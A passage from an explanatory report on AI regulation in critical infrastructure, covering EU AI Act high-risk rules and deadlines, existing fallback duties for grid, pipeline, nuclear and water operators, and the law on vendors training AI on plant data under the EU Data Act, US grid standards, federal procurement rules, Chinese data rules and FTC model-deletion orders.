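| Forecast of pump maintenance | Probably not | A failure normally costs money, unless the pump protects people |
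| Search tool for manuals | Probably not | It has no safety function of its own |
| Intrusion detector | No, if it is used solely for cybersecurity | The preamble excludes such components |

An AI function can be high-risk even if it only gives advice. The pressure monitor may just raise an alarm, while a model that adjusts pumps directly to save electricity might not be a safety component. An engineer deciding which functions most need a switch would use a different test, based mainly on how much control the AI has over equipment.

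The EU Act also exempts AI that poses no significant risk because it performs a narrow procedural task, prepares for a human assessment, improves finished human work or detects deviations from past decisions. Montana excludes almost the same four uses in almost the same words. A vendor that relies on the EU exemption must document why it applies, so an operator can ask for that document before buying.

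Vendors and operators originally had until 2 August 2026 to comply. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Systems already on the market before that date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private water company that installs a controller in mid-2027 could therefore use it for 20 years without the Act requiring a stop function. The company can require one itself by writing the requirements of Article 14 into the purchase contract.

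### What existing safety rules already require

Regulators had reasons to require a fallback long before AI, because ordinary computers and control rooms fail too. Some of their rules would force an operator to prepare for losing an AI function, even though the rules do not mention AI:

| Rule | What it requires | What it leaves open for AI |
|---|---|---|
| North American grid standard EOP-008 | Grid control centres must have a backup that can take over within two hours, and must test it every year for at least two hours | The backup may run the same AI |
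| US gas pipeline rule 49 CFR 192.631 | Operators must test a communications plan for safe manual operation every year | Smaller distribution companies are exempt |
| US nuclear design criteria | The protection system must still work if a control system fails | Normal operation need not continue without the AI |
| US Safe Drinking Water Act, section 1433 | Water systems serving more than 3,300 people must assess risks to their automated systems and have an emergency plan | No express duty to be able to run without automation |
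| EU cybersecurity directive NIS2 | Essential services must plan for business continuity and crisis management | No set period or test for running without a particular system |

The pipeline rule comes closest to Montana's original fallback duty because it requires an annual test related to manual operation. The grid standard also requires a real test, but a two-hour test can't show whether staff could manage without a forecasting model for three months. Switching to the backup centre also doesn't help if it uses the same faulty model as the main one.

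In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, British and US nuclear regulators say that how much care an AI system needs depends mainly on the consequences of its failure and its degree of autonomy. By that standard, the document search tool at Diablo Canyon needs far less care than an AI that adjusts a reactor's cooling would. The paper sets out principles and creates no new legal duty.

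According to the Senate floor analysis, California's utility commission has no safety requirements for AI in electricity and gas operations and may not know which models the utilities use. But it has broad power to require safe and reliable service, and some of its general rules are stricter than McNerney's first proposal. SB 1011 would have given utilities 24 hours to report certain incidents involving automated decisions, while the existing rules require them to report serious incidents within two hours during working time and four hours otherwise.

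### Is a statutory switch worth having?

The case against a special law is that regulators should require a result, such as continuous supply, and let operators decide how to achieve it. Such a rule applies equally to a failed AI model, a broken cable and a flooded control room. It also avoids the problem in both versions of SB 1011, because nobody has to decide whether a recloser or a 20-year-old outage system is AI. A legal duty to install a switch could even do harm if operators treated the switch as proof that they were prepared. A water company could fit one to its dosing model and pass an inspection without having any staff who know how to choose a dose.

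But rules about results bind the operator, who can't always add a switch to a product that someone else designed. For example, a separate controller can't block the model's commands if the model is built into the device that moves the valve. Only the vendor can solve that problem, and the EU Act is the only measure described here that legally requires the vendor to do so.

The two kinds of rule therefore work best together. Vendors would have to supply a way to stop each AI function that can affect equipment, and operators would have to show in a yearly test that they can maintain essential service with those functions off. Montana's bill, as introduced, contained most of the requirements for operators. But it required nothing of vendors, so if a water company had an AI function it couldn't turn off, the company rather than the vendor would have been breaking the law.

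## Does the law limit vendors' training on plant data?

Few laws stop a vendor from training on plant data. The European Union comes closest to a general limit. Since September 2025, the maker of a connected machine has needed a contract with the machine's user before using the non-personal data that the machine produces. The United States has no equivalent, only narrower rules for federal agencies and parts of the power grid. Other operators mostly depend on the terms of their own contracts.

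### Why privacy law rarely settles the matter

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable people. A bearing's temperature isn't information about a person, so a vendor can normally train on it without the GDPR applying. Some plant data, such as shift logs with names or water meter readings from a house, does identify people. A vendor that trains on such data for its own purposes needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

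*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that EU governments agreed in October on a position that would let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", as long as people can object. The governments also chose to keep the existing definition of personal data, according to *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White), so machine readings would stay outside the GDPR.

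Owning the equipment doesn't settle whether a vendor may train on its data either, because in many legal systems the owner of a sensor doesn't own the facts it records. Copyright protects original expression, which an automatic list of temperatures lacks. The EU also gives a special right to companies that invest in building databases, but its Data Act excludes data from connected products, so a manufacturer can't use that right to claim its customers' readings.

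### The EU's contract rule

The European Union's Data Act (*Regulation (EU) 2023/2854*, 2023) regulates who may obtain and use the data, but does not name an owner. In *Internet of Things Data within the Context of the Data Act*, von Hagen describes a relationship between three parties: the user, the data holder and the data recipient. At a wind farm, the user is the company that owns the turbines, the data holder is typically the turbine maker that collects their readings, and a data recipient could be an independent repair firm.

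Article 4(13) allows a data holder to use readily available non-personal data only under a contract with the user. It also bans the data holder from using the data to learn about the user's finances, assets, production methods or use of the product in ways that could undermine the user's commercial position. Under Article 3, a company that offers a digital service with the product must disclose beforehand whether it expects to use the data itself, and for what purposes.

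The main weakness of the contract rule is that a signature satisfies it. The Act's preamble lists improving products and developing new ones among the purposes a contract may allow, and training a shared model fits both. But under the preamble, any change to the contract should depend on the user's informed agreement, which would make it harder for a vendor to add training through an update that an engineer clicks to accept.

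The rule also misses some of the data that operators most want to protect:

| Data | Does the contract rule apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration readings from a turbine's sensors | Yes | The turbine generates them in use |
| A network diagram | Probably not | An engineer drew it; no product generated it |
| A fault model trained on the readings | Probably not | The preamble excludes information derived through complex algorithms |
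| A household's water meter readings | No | They are personal data, so the GDPR applies |

Small manufacturers are exempt too, unless they belong to a larger group or work as a subcontractor for one. EU law defines "small" as having fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, which would include many AI start-ups.

### A turbine maker that wants vibration data

Suppose a manufacturer maintains 40 turbines at a German wind farm and receives their vibration readings to plan repairs. It now wants to use the readings to train a fault-detection model that it will sell to all its customers.

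If the existing contract covers only repairs, the manufacturer needs a new agreement before it trains on the plant's data. This applies even to turbines it installed in 2015, because only the Act's product-design rule is limited to newer equipment. The operator can refuse, allow training for one named model, or ask for payment.

Even if the operator agrees, the manufacturer may not use the readings to harm the operator's commercial position. If they show that the gearboxes are wearing out, for example, the manufacturer probably can't use that to demand a higher price for the next maintenance contract. The preamble gives a similar example of a company using data about a farm's performance when negotiating to buy its produce. The ban would rarely prevent a manufacturer from training a fault model, because the training does not by itself harm the operator's commercial position.

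The manufacturer also may not give the raw readings to another company, except to fulfil its contract with the operator. If it wants an AI company to build the model, the contract should name that company and bar it from keeping the data. The manufacturer is probably allowed to sell the finished model, but the preamble permits the sale of derived data only if nobody can recover a specific customer's data from it. A model that has memorised readings might fail that test, though it is unclear whether a court would treat a model as derived data.

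An independent AI company's duties depend on how it gets the readings. If the operator asks the manufacturer to send them, Article 6 allows the AI company to use them only for purposes agreed with the operator. The company must also erase them once they are no longer needed, unless the operator agrees otherwise. If the operator's staff upload the same readings from their own historian, Article 6 does not apply. An operator can therefore gain legal protection by having the manufacturer send the data. But the Act bars the largest platform companies, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon, from receiving data this way.

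### Terms that an operator couldn't negotiate

A manufacturer could still tell the operator to accept training on its data or buy turbines elsewhere. Article 13 offers some help by making unfair terms on data unenforceable if one business imposed them on another. It covers any data that businesses use under a contract, so it can protect network diagrams as well as vibration readings.

An operator has a claim only if it tried to negotiate the term and failed, so even a small utility should object in writing and keep the reply. The vendor must then prove that it did not impose the term.

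The Act presumes a term is unfair if it lets the vendor use the operator's data in a way that seriously harms the operator's legitimate interests, especially if the data is commercially sensitive. The vendor can try to rebut that presumption. A term that excludes or limits liability for deliberate acts or gross negligence is always unfair, so a vendor that deliberately misused plant data couldn't rely on an imposed cap of one year's fees. But courts cannot use the rule to review whether the price is adequate, so a vendor could still charge more to customers that refuse to let it train on their data.

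Municipal utilities are less clearly protected. The Act counts public bodies as users, so the contract rule protects them, but the unfair-terms rule protects only "enterprises", and a city department that sells water may or may not be one.

Turbine contracts can run for decades, so the signing date also affects whether the unfair-terms rule applies. The rule covers contracts signed after 12 September 2025. From 12 September 2027, it will also cover older contracts that have no end date or that run until at least January 2034. A 20-year contract signed in 2020 will therefore be covered from 2027, but a 10-year contract signed in 2022 will not, because it ends in 2032.

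The Act required the European Commission to recommend model contract terms before 12 September 2025. The Commission presented them in November 2025, and they are voluntary. Its expert group's draft listed developing new products, including AI, among the purposes a user could agree to. An operator that starts from such a list has to delete that item if it does not want the vendor to train on its data.

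### Trade secrets and the Digital Omnibus

The Data Act's trade-secret rules mainly protect vendors, and they can restrict an operator that wants to train its own model on its own readings, which the manufacturer may hold. Under Article 4, the manufacturer can insist on confidentiality measures before it hands over data that contains its trade secrets, and can withhold the data if the operator doesn't agree to the measures or breaks them. In exceptional cases, it can refuse outright if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause it serious economic damage. It must explain a refusal in writing and notify the regulator.

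An operator that gets the data may use it to train a model that competes with the manufacturer's maintenance service, but not to develop a competing turbine.

The Digital Omnibus, which has already postponed duties under the EU AI Act, also includes data proposals that are not yet law. The Commission's November 2025 proposal, set out article by article in Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act proposed by European Commission* (2025), would not change the contract rule but could make it easier for vendors to refuse to share data. Simmons & Simmons' *Regulating Data* (2026) explains that the proposal would allow a refusal where disclosure creates a high risk that trade secrets reach companies based in, or controlled from, countries with weaker protection. A European water company with an owner in such a country might then be unable to get readings from its own pumps.

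Committees in the European Parliament disagree about the new ground for refusal. The legal affairs committee's draft opinion would delete it. The internal market committee's draft would stop manufacturers from relying on general assumptions about a country and would require regulators to review refusals quickly. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Rudl expects Parliament's position in February, and negotiations between Parliament and the Council can start only after that.

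In APA-OTS's *Österreich fordert mehr Rechtssicherheit und Innovationskraft im europäischen Datenrecht* (2026), Austria's government called for the law to go further and make non-personal product data easier to use for AI. Depending on its wording, such a change could weaken the contract rule. Austria, Germany and Estonia then voted against the Council's position.

### What US rules cover

No general US law requires a turbine maker to get a contract before it uses a customer's readings. The rules that do exist protect particular operators or particular kinds of data:

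| Rule | Operators covered | Effect on vendor training | What it leaves to bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade-secret law | Any operator whose data qualifies | Bars use without consent | Whatever the contract permits |
| Grid standard CIP-011 | Owners and operators of the more important grid systems | Makes the utility protect information about those systems | Most sensor readings |
| Grid standard CIP-013 | Largely the same | None directly; requires a plan for supply-chain security | All terms on training |
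| White House memorandum M-25-22 | Federal agencies | Tells them to bar training on their non-public data without consent | All state, local and private operators |
| Proposed federal clause 552.239-7001 | Agencies that buy through certain federal contracts | Would bar training on government data | Predictive models |

To count as a trade secret, information must have economic value because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it secret. A factory's control logic may well qualify. A city water department may find it harder to show economic value, because it has no competitors. Consent is the larger obstacle to a claim, because many vendors' standard terms already let them use customer data to improve their products. An operator that sends data to a vendor with no duty to keep it confidential may lose trade secret protection.

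The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. One of them, CIP-011, requires utilities to identify and protect information that someone could use to attack their important control systems, such as network layouts and collections of network addresses. It covers diagrams that the EU's contract rule probably misses, but leaves out most of the readings that the EU rule protects. CIP-011 does not mention training, but a utility that lets a vendor train on a protected diagram would still have to show how it keeps the diagram confidential, which is difficult once traces of it are in a shared model.

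CIP-013 requires utilities to plan for security risks when they buy equipment and software for those systems. The plan must cover six subjects:

- notice of security incidents at the vendor
- coordination of the response to them
- notice when a vendor's employee should lose access
- disclosure of known weaknesses
- checks that software is genuine
- control of the vendor's remote access

None of these restricts what the vendor does with data. The standard also expressly excludes the actual contract terms and the vendor's compliance with them from the duty to carry out the plan.

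Both standards apply mainly to systems that NERC classes as having a high or medium impact on the grid. A power plant usually needs at least 1,500 megawatts at one site to reach the medium class by size alone, so a 200-megawatt wind farm normally doesn't qualify. If the turbine maker in the earlier example trained on the operator's vibration readings in Texas under a contract that didn't mention training, the operator would have to argue that the readings were trade secrets. Under the same contract in Germany, the turbine maker could not train on them.

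### The government as a customer

The US government has given itself stronger protection than it gives private operators. In April 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-22, a memo on how agencies buy AI. It directs them to write contracts that permanently ban vendors from using non-public agency data, or the AI's outputs, to train publicly or commercially available AI without the agency's explicit consent. The ban covers predictive models as well as chatbots, so it could protect readings from a federal dam.

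The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, is turning this policy into a standard clause. *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* describes an early draft that covered "Artificial Intelligence Systems" in general. On 17 June 2026, the GSA published a narrower version that covers only large language models (Venable, *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data*, 2026). According to PilieroMazza, the GSA revised the clause in response to industry concerns about scope and feasibility. At a federal dam, the clause would therefore cover a search assistant for manuals but not a model that detects turbine faults.

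Within that scope, the clause would protect everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates under the contract, according to Alston & Bird. Vendors would also have to report incidents within 72 hours and reduce risks from foreign control, according to PubKGroup. The clause exempts language models that are built into commercial products or are only incidental to the work.

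The most useful feature of the proposed GSA clause for other operators to copy is its reach along the supply chain. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) reports that the duties would pass to developers, integrators and service providers that have no contract with the government. The clause was still a proposal on 3 August, when the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of government suppliers, commented on it (*Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001*, 2026).

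### Sending plant data abroad

Some countries restrict where infrastructure data may go, and China's rules are strict. Its Cybersecurity Law requires operators of critical information infrastructure, in sectors such as energy, transport and water, to store "important data" from their Chinese operations inside the country. They must pass a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Viewing the data from another country also counts as sending it abroad, so a vendor's engineer in Munich couldn't log in to see a Chinese power company's important data unless the company had passed the assessment.

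The effect depends on which data counts as important. Under rules from 2024, a company need not treat data as important for an export assessment unless the authorities have told the company that the data is important or published a description that covers it. Maps of a power grid are more likely to qualify than vibration readings from one pump. The storage rule does not stop a vendor from training inside China. It is less clear whether the vendor could then take the trained model abroad, since the model would contain traces of the data.

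The EU has no comparable storage rule for industrial data, and it generally bars member states from imposing their own except for public security. The Data Act requires cloud providers to guard against foreign governments' demands for non-personal data held in the EU when complying would conflict with European law. Providers must usually tell the customer about such a demand before complying. These requirements address the agencies' worry about foreign power over vendors only for cloud services, and they do not restrict training.

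Since 2025, Lithuania has banned manufacturers based in countries it considers a threat, notably China, from remotely accessing the control systems of larger solar parks, wind farms and batteries. The ban is meant to prevent remote shutdowns, but it can also stop some plant readings from reaching the manufacturer.

### Remedies after training

Regulators have sometimes ordered companies to delete models as well as data. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this in several settlements:

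| Company | Year | What the company had to delete |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | Face-recognition models built with users' photos |
| WW International, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Models built with data collected unlawfully from children |
| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Face images from its shops, and models built with them |

All three cases concerned personal data, and there appears to be no public order to delete a model trained on industrial data. The FTC's power to act against deceptive practices could cover such models. In January 2024, its staff warned companies that sell access to AI models that they could be ordered to delete models if they broke promises about customers' data, including that of business customers. But an operator can't bring a case under that law itself. It can only complain to the FTC, which may not act.

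In the EU, an operator can complain to its national regulator. In Germany, that has been the Federal Network Agency since 30 May 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons. National law sets the penalties. The Data Act's strongest remedy is in Article 11, which can require a company that misuses data to erase it and stop using "derivative data or services" built on it, which could include a trained model. However, the article applies to companies that received the data from a data holder, as an independent AI firm might, and not to a manufacturer that is itself the data holder. If the turbine maker trains without permission, the operator has to rely on the regulator's general powers or go to court.

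Courts in the EU and the US can stop a company from using stolen trade secrets, and in some cases order it to destroy what it made with them. The operator would first have to prove that the vendor trained on its data, which is difficult without the vendor's records. Under US federal law, it would also have to sue within three years of when it discovered the misuse or should have. For a simple breach of contract, courts more readily award money than order a company to destroy a model, which makes a withdrawal clause more useful.
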